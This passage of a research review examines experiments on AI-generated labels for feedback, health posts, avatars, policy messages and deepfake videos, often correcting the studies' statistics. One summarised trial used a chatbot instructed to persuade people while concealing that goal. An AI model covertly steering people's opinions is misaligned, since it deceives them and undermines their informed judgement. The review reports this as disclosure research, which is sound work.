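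Russian-speaking students reacted much more strongly. In *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts* (Matveev and Matveeva, 2026), 183 of them read the same AI-generated passage of about 280 words on superconductors. The passage ended with no label, "AI-generated", or "AI-generated, human-edited". Trust averaged 5.6 out of 7 without a label and 4.1 with "AI-generated", a drop of about 1.5 standard deviations. Willingness to use or share the text fell from 5.3 to 3.9. With "AI-generated, human-edited", trust averaged 5.4 and willingness 5.1, both close to the ratings without a label.

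The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports two sets of results for the same quiz-score comparisons, and one set would require at least 208 participants. The averages may still be right, but the effect is at least three times as large as in the other trials and should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Each participant saw four posts, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss, from the Instagram account of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The researchers showed the posts as they would appear on Facebook, Instagram or LinkedIn. As far as they knew, the CDC had not used AI to make the posts, so the trial measures the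 effect of a label on professional work by people.

Each participant belonged to one of five groups. One saw the posts with no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI. Two more saw a badge and a caption, either "This message was edited by AI" or "This message was generated by AI." The last group was told about the use of AI only after reading all four posts. Long and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

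Labels shown with the posts lowered message credibility by 0.18 points out of 7, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The interval around that estimate is about 0.10 to 0.26, so the effect is almost certainly real but small. Whether the label read "edited" or "generated" made no significant difference.

That result can be reconciled with the Russian one if readers care mainly about who checked the text. "Edited by AI" suggests that a machine made the final edits, while "human-edited" suggests that a person did. Rosa-García similarly advises teachers to review AI-generated material themselves and tell students that they have done so.

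### Whether people remember less

After each post, Long and colleagues asked two multiple-choice questions about facts shown in the image. People who had seen an AI label did worse (p = 0.01). The paper describes this as 17% less information retained, which overstates the result because the 17% is a drop in the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one). Participants got about 79% of the questions right overall, or 3.8 right answers for each wrong one. A 17% drop lowers that to 3.1, or 76% right.

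The label therefore lowered scores by about two or three percentage points, or roughly a fifth of a question out of eight. If learners had lost 17% of the information, they would have answered about one more question wrong on average. The drop was about 0.2 standard deviations, but it may be smaller, since the interval for the odds runs from 5% to 28% lower. A trial the size of Murcia's would probably have missed it.

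Distraction from the image probably doesn't explain the result. Long and colleagues showed another group an equivalent-looking badge that denied AI use, and that group learned as much as people who saw no badge. The researchers suspect that readers expected less from AI and so paid less attention, but they did not measure attention or reading time.

Another possible explanation is that some learners remembered what the post said but doubted it and answered from prior belief. A multiple-choice question about antibiotics does not distinguish them from learners who forgot. Credibility stayed high in every group, so such doubt can't have been common, but even uncommon doubt could explain a loss of only two or three answers in a hundred. Asking learners separately what the post said and what they think is true would show whether they had forgotten it or doubted it.

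Matveev and Matveeva found no significant effect of labels on a five-question quiz, with averages of 4.1 without a label, 4.0 with "AI-generated" and 4.2 with "AI-generated, human-edited". The design can't support their conclusion that any harm to learning is negligible, because the label came at the end of the passage. Most students would have finished reading before they reached it, so it could hardly have reduced the effort they put into the text. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little room for differences to show. They report that a formal test could not establish that the groups were equivalent to within half a question.

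König and colleagues asked everyone to retell the information in a WhatsApp message to a friend. This would have made a natural recall test, but for this study they analysed only whether the messages mentioned AI. Of the 569 people who wrote a message, 17 mentioned it.

All of these tests came within minutes of reading, so they may have missed effects that appear later. *The impact of perceived human and computer interaction on collaborative learning* reports an experiment in which older adults did a learning task with a partner they believed to be either a human or a computer. Learning did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but people later recalled the material more accurately if they had learned with the "human". They also found learning with the "computer" harder and were less confident about how they had done. Working with a partner differs from watching a lecture,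 so this is only a hint that a label's harm could show up after a delay.

### True and false explanations

The text trials so far used accurate material, so a label could at best have no effect. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, also included false material, which let them measure discernment. They had GPT-4 write eight posts about food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours that a Chinese fact-checking site had debunked.

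In spring 2024, 433 people in China read all eight posts, knowing that some were wrong, and rated each one's reliability from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly chose which posts carried a red notice at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's statistical model, relative to the rating of a labelled true post.

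| Rating relative to a labelled true post | True posts | False posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| Label | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

Without a label, readers rated true posts 0.84 points higher than false ones. With a label, they rated false posts slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The label lowered ratings of true posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings of false ones by 0.71. Lin and Zhang had predicted the opposite effects.

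They suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which helps a false claim that sounds factual, and with coldness, which hurts a true post that depends on good explanation. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that readers stopped judging the labelled posts by their content and rated them all about the same. In that case, the label acted as a shortcut that replaced readers' judgement instead of simply lowering their trust.

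The warning label's effect on some posts depended on people's attitudes to AI. On the food posts, the label raised belief in false claims by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI and by 0.69 among those with relatively negative views. It also lowered belief in true posts more among people who were sceptical of AI.

This result may not generalise. Lin and Zhang used only eight posts and a single rating for each. In the pretest used to choose the posts, the false ones scored between 1.5 and 2.5 and the true ones above 3.5, so the false posts had more room to rise than to fall. Lin and Zhang also point out that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than the Western audiences in most disclosure research. But the result shows that trials with only accurate material can miss how disclosure affects false material. With the true posts alone, Lin and Zhang would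 have reported a modest loss of credibility, much as other studies have.

### Finding out afterwards

The last of the five groups in the CDC experiment read and rated all four posts before being told about any AI use. They then saw a notice in the survey that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI to make posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. After that, they rated the CDC itself.

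People who learned of the AI use only afterward rated the CDC's trustworthiness 0.51 points out of 7 lower than people who never learned of it, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. For people who saw the label with the posts, the difference was 0.01, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.17. The label lowered the posts' credibility somewhat. Disclosing the AI use from the start largely avoided the loss of trust in the agency, but it did not make the CDC seem significantly more transparent than saying nothing.

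Participants learned from the notice that AI had been used, that this had been deliberately hidden and that the press had exposed it, so Long and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. In a university, the nearest equivalent would be a student newspaper reporting that a department had secretly replaced its lecturers with avatars. A lecturer who mentions at the end of a module that a clone recorded the videos might lose much less trust, but the experiment did not test this.

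A related experiment on news had similar results. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) reports that among 997 people, an AI byline shown from the start did not significantly change credibility, readability or usefulness. Revealing concealed AI use afterwards lowered the credibility of both the articles and their source. The CDC experiment could not have found a similar drop for its posts, because participants rated them before seeing the notice.

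### Which predictions survive

Four of the trials report enough to put the label's effect in standard deviations, with a minus sign where the label lowered the result.

| Trial | People | Effect on a rating | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa-García | 97 | −0.40 (usefulness) | No test |
| Long and colleagues | 1,500 | −0.22 (credibility) | About −0.2 |
| König and colleagues | 774 | −0.14 (trustworthiness), not significant | No test |
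| Matveev and Matveeva | 183 | −1.48 (trust) | −0.12, not significant |

The best-supported prediction is that a label lowers credibility, at least for accurate material, though the loss was modest in the two largest trials. In the CDC experiment, an early label lowered ratings of the posts but left trust in the CDC intact. This fits algorithm aversion better than Schilke and Reimann's explanation, doubts about legitimacy. Those doubts fit the late-discovery group, whose members had learned of something that looked like deception.

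The idea that labels affect ratings but not learning rests on one small trial in which learners saw the label too late. In the CDC experiment, the label lowered test scores about as much as it lowered credibility. This somewhat supports the prediction that labels reduce effort. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) also supports it, finding that learners spent more time on a task when they believed their feedback came from a human instructor. But social agency theory can't easily explain the CDC result, because a post about strep throat has no instructor for learners to feel a partnership with.

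An avatar that looks at the viewer and says "you" offers something like partnership, so labelling it as AI-generated could do more harm than labelling a health post. It could also do less harm, since students with an exam to pass have reasons to pay attention that people scrolling through health posts do not. Only a test of transfer after a lesson with a labelled avatar would settle this.

Little evidence suggests that a label makes people examine content more closely. Students in Murcia who were told the presenter was AI-generated complained about the avatar's appearance, and readers in China who saw labels became worse at telling true posts from false ones. But neither group had anything to check the content against, and none of these trials tested a label with instructions for checking a claim.

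The prediction that labels have no effect because people miss them is right for some labels. The students in Murcia saw the disclosure on a form they had to fill in, while the German readers saw a line under a text, and about a third of them could later describe that line correctly. A caption in the corner of a lecture video is probably more like the German line than the Murcia form, because it competes with the slides and the speaker for attention. Some of the Sydney students missed their label.

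## Trials that credit identical feedback to a person or to AI

Most lecture trials end with a questionnaire or a short quiz, which measures little of how hard learners worked. Feedback trials can measure effort by recording whether learners who get comments on an essay or a computer program rewrite it, test it again or leave it alone. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether an AI label makes people try less, although the AI in them writes comments rather than presenting.

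Comparing a teacher's feedback with an AI's does not isolate the effect of the label, because the comments differ too. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, pooled 41 such studies with 4,813 students. In the studies that compared performance after feedback, students with AI feedback did 0.25 standard deviations better on average, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.60). Results varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a large advantage for either side. Kaliisa and colleagues searched the literature in January 2024, and only five of the studies used generative AI. Twenty used rule-based programs such as Grammarly.

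Newer comparisons also find similar learning. In *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, students revised their essays about equally well after AI and teacher feedback (within 0.35 standard deviations), but the teacher's feedback left them more interested in the task for its own sake. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) found that learners trusted the two kinds of feedback about equally, even though they knew which they had. To test the effect of the label alone, a researcher can have one large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) write all the feedback and change only the named source.

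### A teaching assistant called Cass

Caitlin Morris and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab ran two trials of this kind in 2026 and gave both papers the title *Same Feedback, Different Source*. People recruited online took a four-part tutorial on making pictures with code. After each part they submitted a program, and the language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote comments on its code and design. The comments varied with each learner's program, but the model and its instructions were the same for everyone.

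The first trial, published in February, was a pilot with 25 people. Some saw the heading "AI-Generated Feedback" and others saw "Your TA: Cass", which indicated a human teaching assistant. On the part about color, learners who saw the "Cass" heading worked for an average of 18.9 minutes and the others for 7.0 (d = 1.56). On the part about interaction, the averages were 16.4 and 8.9 minutes (d = 0.88). Both groups found the comments about equally helpful.

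Only those two parts had significant differences. Over the whole tutorial the gap in time was 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few people. The pilot also varied the delay along with the label. AI comments arrived within five seconds, while comments from "Cass" took about two minutes. A two-minute wait cannot by itself explain a twelve-minute gap, but a pause might give people time to think of something else to try.

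In April, Morris and Maes reported a larger trial with 148 people in three groups. Two groups got comments labelled as AI, one after 5 seconds and the other after 60 seconds. The third got comments labelled as a human assistant's after 60 seconds. Among people given the AI label, those who waited 60 seconds wrote more complex programs than those who waited 5 seconds (d = 0.55), but did not spend more time on the tutorial. Some of the apparent benefit of a human assistant might therefore come from the pause, which the pilot's design could not have shown.

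Only 27 of the 50 people in the human-assistant group believed the label or were unsure about it. These 27 averaged 948 seconds on each part, compared with 741 seconds for people who had the AI label and the same wait (d = 0.61, p = 0.013). The difference narrowly missed the 0.01 significance threshold that Morris and Maes had set because they were testing five measures of behavior. The 27 people's programs were not significantly longer or more complex.

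### What happens when the whole group is counted

Random assignment makes groups alike, on average, in everything except the label. Excluding 23 people from one group undoes this, because those who remain may differ from those excluded. Trusting or enthusiastic learners may be more likely to believe in Cass and also to work longer, whatever the label, while the AI groups still included their least enthusiastic members. Before collecting the data, Morris and Maes had planned to exclude people who did not believe in Cass, so they did not choose this analysis to fit the results, but planning it does not make the groups comparable.

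Random assignment supports comparing all 50 people who got the human label with the 49 who got the AI label after the same wait. The paper's effect sizes give a rough estimate of this difference when believers and disbelievers are weighted by their numbers. In the table, a plus sign means that the human-label group did more than the AI-label group.

| Measure | Believers (27) | Disbelievers (23) | All 50, estimated |
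|---|---|---|---|
| Time on task | +0.61 | −0.70 | About 0 |
| Time with the tutorial window in focus | +0.56 | −0.68 | About 0 |
| Length of code | +0.33 | −0.82 | About −0.2 |
| Complexity of code | +0.22 | −0.77 | About −0.2 |

On average, naming a human assistant did not make people work longer, and a trial this size could not reliably detect differences as small as the other two. Morris and Maes still emphasise the result for believers, which is the basis for saying that a human label increases effort. That result may be right, but d = 0.61 overstates its support for the prediction that an AI label reduces effort.

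### Learners who did not believe the label

The 23 disbelievers did worse than people who were told their feedback came from AI. Their programs were shorter and simpler, and 26% of them said they had skimmed the comments, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. They were also less interested in the tutorial. One participant said "the feedback was pretty clearly from an AI".

Morris and Maes suggest that learners put in less effort when they sense a pretence, whereas an openly labelled AI gives them no deception to resent. If so, passing off AI work as a person's could be worse than disclosing it. They call this finding exploratory because participants were not randomly assigned to disbelieve the label.

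The results could also arise if the label had no effect and belief only separated keen learners from bored ones. Believers would then do better than the AI group and disbelievers worse, but together they would average the same as the AI group. The time results follow this pattern. Participants said whether they believed the label only after finishing the tutorial, so someone who had been bored for an hour may have been readier to say the assistant was fake. Believers and disbelievers had similar coding experience and similar opinions of AI beforehand, but groups of 27 and 23 can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and those questions do not measure patience or general suspicion. The code results fit this explanation less well, because the disbelievers fell further below the AI group than the believers rose above it. A trial that randomly assigned learners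 to a convincing or an unconvincing human assistant would be a better test.

Research on emotional support has a similar result. In Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 6,282 people across nine studies received sympathetic replies written by AI. They found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped write a "human" reply found it less empathic and supportive. Because participants again formed this suspicion themselves, it may reflect their own traits or the quality of the reply they received.

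The 46% rate of disbelief probably would not hold for a teacher the student has met. It is more relevant to a stranger on a screen, or to a teacher whose comments don't sound like them.

### Ratings and behavior often disagree

The best evidence that a label changes what people do comes from a workplace. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) analysed a field experiment with 265 employees of a financial services company. The company randomly decided whether AI or a manager produced each employee's performance feedback, and separately whether the employee was told it came from AI or from a manager, so some employees received a manager's feedback believing it came from AI. This full two-by-two design can separate the effect of the presenter from the effect of the label, and no lecture trial described so far has used it.

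Employees who actually received AI feedback performed 12.9% better than those who received a manager's feedback. Those told that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager. Even with the label, AI feedback was better overall. The drop was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. Surveys suggested that it came from lower trust in the quality of the feedback and fear of being replaced by AI. Students have little reason to fear that a lecture avatar will take their job, so a label on a lesson might do less harm.

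Trials with students do not consistently find a loss of effort:

- In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 US college students recruited online read the same message with an AI label or a human instructor's label. The human label made it seem more useful, more personally relevant and easier to act on, but did not significantly change how much students engaged in revising their work.
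- In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, language learners rated identical feedback lower when it carried an AI label, yet those learners replaced more of their text when revising (d = 0.70). This is the opposite of what the reduced-effort prediction implies, though more replacements do not necessarily make a better text.

The same pattern appears when people guess the source for themselves. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers feedback on a lesson goal without saying whether ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow student had written it. Only 36% of those who received ChatGPT's feedback identified its source, about what guessing would achieve. Those who credited it to a human thought it fairer and more useful. When participants rewrote the goal, however, only the quality of the feedback predicted how many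 of its suggestions they used. The analysis of the rewriting covered just 160 people, so it could have missed a modest effect of belief.

In some trials, students' ratings are a poor guide to the quality of feedback. Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser (2026), in *Can students judge like experts?*, found that 472 science and engineering students judged feedback largely by how credible they thought its provider was. But in *Quality counts?*, 173 students rated good feedback above poor feedback whichever label it had. The difference was easy to see because only the good feedback included worked examples and references to the student's text. A label may matter most when learners can't easily tell good work from bad, which is often true of beginners watching a lecture.

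In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), online workers who were told that AI would evaluate their work produced more than those who expected a human judge, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. A researcher who counted only words or minutes would have concluded that AI evaluation made people work harder.

None of the trials described here tested retention or transfer at a later date. The closest is an older experiment by Anastasiya Lipnevich and Jeffrey Smith, in which crediting detailed comments on an essay to a computer or an instructor made little difference to students' performance.

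### From written feedback to a recorded presenter

Students who think a teacher wrote their feedback may value the time the teacher spent. In the trial with 282 students, the belief that the provider had put in effort statistically accounted for the higher ratings under the human label, while opinions about AI's competence did not. A recorded lecture also shows effort, since someone prepared it and presented it on camera. An AI label could remove that sign of effort even if viewers think the lesson is accurate. A teacher might restore some of it by explaining what they wrote or checked.

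But feedback, unlike a recording, signals that someone has looked at this particular student's work. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), one human tutor chatted with 27 computer science students, each of whom had one session with the tutor labelled "human" and one with the tutor labelled "AI". Eleven students questioned whether an AI could really care about them. The human label led some students to work harder and made others anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions. The median rating of connection with the tutor was 19 out of 24 under the human label and 16 under the AI label, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

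A filmed lecturer does not know whether a student is watching or has made a mistake, so the motivation and anxiety that come from being answerable to a person should not depend much on whether the lecturer is real. This is a reason to expect the label to affect effort less with a recorded presenter than with a tutor. Social agency theory suggests the opposite, because even a recording has a voice and a face, which none of the feedback trials had.

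The measures used in these trials apply to lectures better than the numerical results do. Learners in the MIT tutorial could work for as long as they liked, whereas most viewers of a ten-minute video spend ten minutes on it. A lecture trial could instead record how often people pause, rewind or skip, and how long they spend on practice problems afterwards. These measures would show a loss of effort that might not appear in ratings.

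The warning about disbelief may also apply to AI presenters, since many viewers in the Wegmann trial suspected an unlabelled synthetic video. An unlabelled avatar makes a weaker claim than "Your TA: Cass" because nobody has said that it is human, so viewers who see through it may feel less deceived. A clone of the students' own professor makes a stronger claim. The evidence also applies more directly to a clone that answers each student's questions, like the one Jo and colleagues built.

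## Trials of labelled spokespeople, persuasive messages and fake videos

People often rate a message as a little less accurate or authentic when it has an AI label, but it usually changes their minds about as much as it would have without the label. Telling people that a speaker is trying to persuade them, or that a video is fake, clearly reduces the speaker's or video's influence, though some remains. Most trials of ordinary AI labels have used written messages or chatbots, while trials with synthetic speakers on video have mainly tested warnings that the video is fake.

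### A labelled explainer video

In *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust*, Liu and Lu (2026) showed 617 people aged 18 to 25 a video about the Pomodoro Technique, a way of working in short timed sessions. They made the video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Half the participants saw the label "AI-generated" in the upper left corner, and the rest saw no label. Within each half, some people watched a sharp version and others a blurred, compressed copy. The video had a narrator, but the paper does not mention a presenter on screen.

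Liu and Lu conclude that the label made the video seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or the intention to keep using or recommend such videos. Their conclusion about trust is probably wrong, because they report the label's effect for the blurred video as if it covered everyone. Their statistical model estimates that effect, and then how much it differs for the sharp video. The p-values show that the first estimate covers only the blurred video, because they imply that the second estimate is about 1.4 times as uncertain as the first. The ratio would be 2 if the first estimate described the whole sample.

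The table uses the published figures to work out the label's effect on both versions. All ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Blurred video | Sharp video | Average | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.29 | −0.43 to −0.16 |
| Trust | −0.13 | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.06 |
| Intention to keep using such videos | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.12 to +0.22 |
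| Intention to share | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.31 to +0.10 |
| Perceived risk | −0.17 | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.30 to +0.18 |

On average the label lowered trust by about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the credibility loss in the CDC experiment. The drop in trust may partly reflect the same drop in authenticity, since the two scales overlapped so much that Liu and Lu removed a question from each. Viewers were still about as willing to watch similar videos, which makes sense for free time-management advice that is easy to try. Liu and Lu did not test learning, and they excluded people who misidentified the version they had seen, so the results describe viewers who noticed the label.

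*From AI labels to trust* (Fu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports 617 participants in groups of the same sizes as Liu and Lu's, with the same results to three decimal places. Fu, Zhang and Zhang work at a different university and do not cite Liu and Lu. Their paper also gives average authenticity as 4.92 without the label and 4.21 with it, a gap of 0.71, although the coefficients in both papers imply a gap of no more than 0.37. The two papers should count as one trial at most, and the overlap is a reason for caution about the data until the authors explain it.

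### Presenters in advertisements

*Human Presence in Short-Form Video Advertising* reports two experiments on short video advertisements. The first compared advertisements whose creator appeared on screen with advertisements whose creator did not. The second compared an on-screen creator with an AI presenter whose human creator stayed out of sight. In both, viewers responded better when the creator appeared on screen, which the researchers attribute to viewers' belief that the creator had put in more effort and taken more responsibility. The size of this benefit varied with viewers' concern about privacy.

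This is mostly an effect of the presenter, because the second experiment changed both the figure on screen and what viewers knew about the person behind it. But it fits the trial in which 282 students rated feedback more highly when it was labelled as human, because they thought someone had worked harder on it. An advertiser who uses an avatar may lose some goodwill because viewers assume little effort went into the ad.

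Explaining what the AI did might reduce the distrust that a label causes. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* attributes readers' distrust to their assuming that AI did the whole job. A line such as "our pharmacist wrote this script, and an AI-generated presenter reads it" would correct that assumption where it is false. The evidence on such wording is mixed. Matveev and Matveeva's readers trusted a text far more when the label added that a human had edited it, but in the CDC experiment "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". An explanation can also lower trust if it reveals that AI did more than viewers had supposed.

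### Labelled arguments about policy

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford, reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person rated their support for one policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-generated message about it and then rated their support again. The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand. One group read that the message came from an "expert AI model", another that it came from a "policy expert", and a third was not told the source.

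The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label moved it 0.11 points more than messages with no label (95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more), so any loss of persuasion from the label was probably less than a fifth of the average effect. Messages with the AI label moved support 1.04 points less than messages with the human label. This difference was not significant either, but the interval included a loss of up to 2.89 points.

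About 95% of people shown the AI label believed that AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those shown no label. For most readers the label was new information that they accepted, but it made no measurable difference to their views.

Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. One reason may be that the label described the AI as an "expert". A plain "AI-generated" caption has no such endorsement, so it could do worse. Among older participants, the AI label was 3.13 points less effective than the human one. This result came from one of five subgroup analyses and was only just significant, but it is worth testing again because older people are a main audience for health advice.

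*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, by Chuyao Wang and colleagues at the London School of Economics, reports a British experiment from mid-2024. In it, 3,861 adults, recruited through a random sample of addresses, read an article on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The article looked like a BBC News page, and for half the readers it ended with a line attributing it to ChatGPT. The line lowered rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.10 on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by only 0.02 on a five-point scale, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.11.

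The trial by Wang and colleagues can't show that the article persuaded anybody, because they did not ask about support for the policy before people read it, and everyone read an article of some kind. They suggest that support for a major policy reflects settled political views. If so, the article may have had little influence for a label to remove.

Their experiment also gives a reason to expect that labels will lower accuracy ratings less in future. Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. The label lowered their accuracy ratings by roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 points for the other participants. Some of the distrust may have been a reaction to something unfamiliar, since about half the British public had heard little or nothing about generative AI in 2024.

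Older studies often found a larger penalty for AI labels, partly because they asked people to rate a message or its source rather than measuring whether their views changed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the arguments were labelled as written by AI rather than by a human. In another experiment, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. People can call an argument unpersuasive and still be persuaded by it, and Gallegos and colleagues cite research showing that ratings of political messages do not reliably predict how far the messages change people's views.

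The clearest evidence that an AI label can make a message less persuasive comes from health communication. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of corrections to false health claims. Labelling the corrections "AI-written" made them less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. The review also describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which beliefs about the partner made no significant difference, so it is unclear whether these beliefs matter in conversations. Health agencies still have reason to test their own videos, because a label that weakens a correction leaves more people believing the false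 claim.

### Disclosing what the speaker is, and what it wants

In July 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared notices that tell people what a speaker is with notices that tell them what the speaker is trying to achieve. Each of 1,500 British adults rated their view of one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-5.6 and had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal.

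One group saw no notice. Another had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, then saw a banner throughout the chat. The third group saw the same badge with a warning that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The warning named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and stated that it had been told to hide its purpose.

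Support moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the notice about AI, and 6.3 with the notice about AI and intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points as practically no effect. The notice about AI alone easily met that criterion, with an estimated effect of 0.06 points after statistical adjustment.

The notice had little chance of making a difference, because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group, including the one with no notice, said so afterwards. Almost 30% of the people who had seen no notice remembered seeing one. A realistic synthetic presenter is harder to recognise. In the Wegmann trial, nearly half the viewers of the fully synthetic lesson did not identify it as altered. The policy messages offer some evidence for cases where people don't already know, because most readers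 learned something new from the label and it still did not reduce persuasion.

The notice about intent worked much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. People who saw it were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (d = 0.49). They argued back more in their heads, felt more manipulated and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people with no notice, so they did not simply give up on the conversation. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies.

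The result has three limits that matter for anyone who hopes to copy it:

- The notice combined a persuasive goal, the full instructions and an order to conceal the goal. Learning about the concealment may have done much of the work, and a presenter with nothing to hide would have no such order to disclose.
- People gave their views again straight after reading that a machine would try to change them. Some may have moved but been reluctant to admit it.
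- Everyone met a chatbot with the same instructions, so the trial can't show whether the notice protected people from bad arguments more than from good ones.

People who were told the chatbot's intent also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no such effect. An honest health campaign that announced its purpose might therefore persuade fewer people and lose goodwill. But a patient watching a synthetic doctor explain treatment options would probably learn more from being told that a drug company paid for the video than from being told that the doctor is synthetic.

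Disclosure reveals less about intent in an ordinary lecture, because students already know that the lecturer wants to teach them. Intent matters more when the lesson has a sponsor, or when staff training is also meant to win support for a company's decision.

### Warnings that a video is fake

Labels should matter more for images and recordings that appear to show what happened than for arguments, because a photograph or a confession is evidence only if it is real, whereas an argument can be sound whoever makes it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* supports this for pictures in social media posts. In two experiments, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and lowered the intention to share the posts by 0.15 and 0.11.

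Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a stronger notice on video. In their first two experiments, people watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admits in a bar to taking a bribe. The researchers made the fake by filming an actor and replacing his face with another man's. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covers the incriminating words. Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

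In the first experiment, 75 people read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video" before they watched it. They rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, while 100 people who saw the control version rated it at −0.40. More than half of the warned viewers thought him guilty and gave the video's content as a reason. The experiment had no group that watched the fake without a warning, so it shows that the video still influenced warned viewers but not whether the warning reduced that influence.

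The second experiment, with 275 people, filled that gap. It also included real footage of an actor performing the same confession script, and a general warning that deepfakes exist.

| Average guilt rating | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real confession | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Fake confession | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Control version, words covered | −0.29 | Not tested | Not tested |

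Without a warning, the fake video raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points compared with the control. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63%. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so this percentage is rough, but the warning had a far larger effect than the AI labels in any of the message trials.

In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, apologise to her followers for eating meat. This time the researchers generated the fake with AI from a three-minute recording of the actor. Of the people who saw the fake without a warning, 87.5% believed that she had eaten meat and cited the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

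Clark and Lewandowsky stress that even people who accepted the warning leaned towards guilt. In the first experiment, the 52 viewers who said the video was a deepfake gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, the same as the whole warned group. In the second, 47 viewers who had seen either warning and thought the video was fake averaged 0.43. These groups seem to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be genuine has some reason to remain suspicious, so not all of the video's remaining influence is an error, but viewers who were sure it was fake should have gone back to "impossible to say".

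Clark and Lewandowsky caution that participants were judging an invented man, so some may have treated the fake video as the story they were supposed to work with, as people do when they watch a film. Participants' written explanations showed no sign of this, but the researchers can't rule it out. A warning might do more to reduce the influence of a fake video of a real person whom viewers know something about.

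### When the fake is an accusation

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash and then watched a synthetic woman on a podcast accuse a local politician of being the driver. The researchers made her with Synthesia, which other researchers used for lecture avatars. Some viewers first read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake, so its claims were probably untrue. A control group read about the crash but saw no video.

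The warning lowered the guilt ratings by about 0.76 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. Warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than the control group did. The larger samples make it unlikely that the earlier result was due to chance, but the story was again fictional, so Clark and Lewandowsky's caveat still applies.

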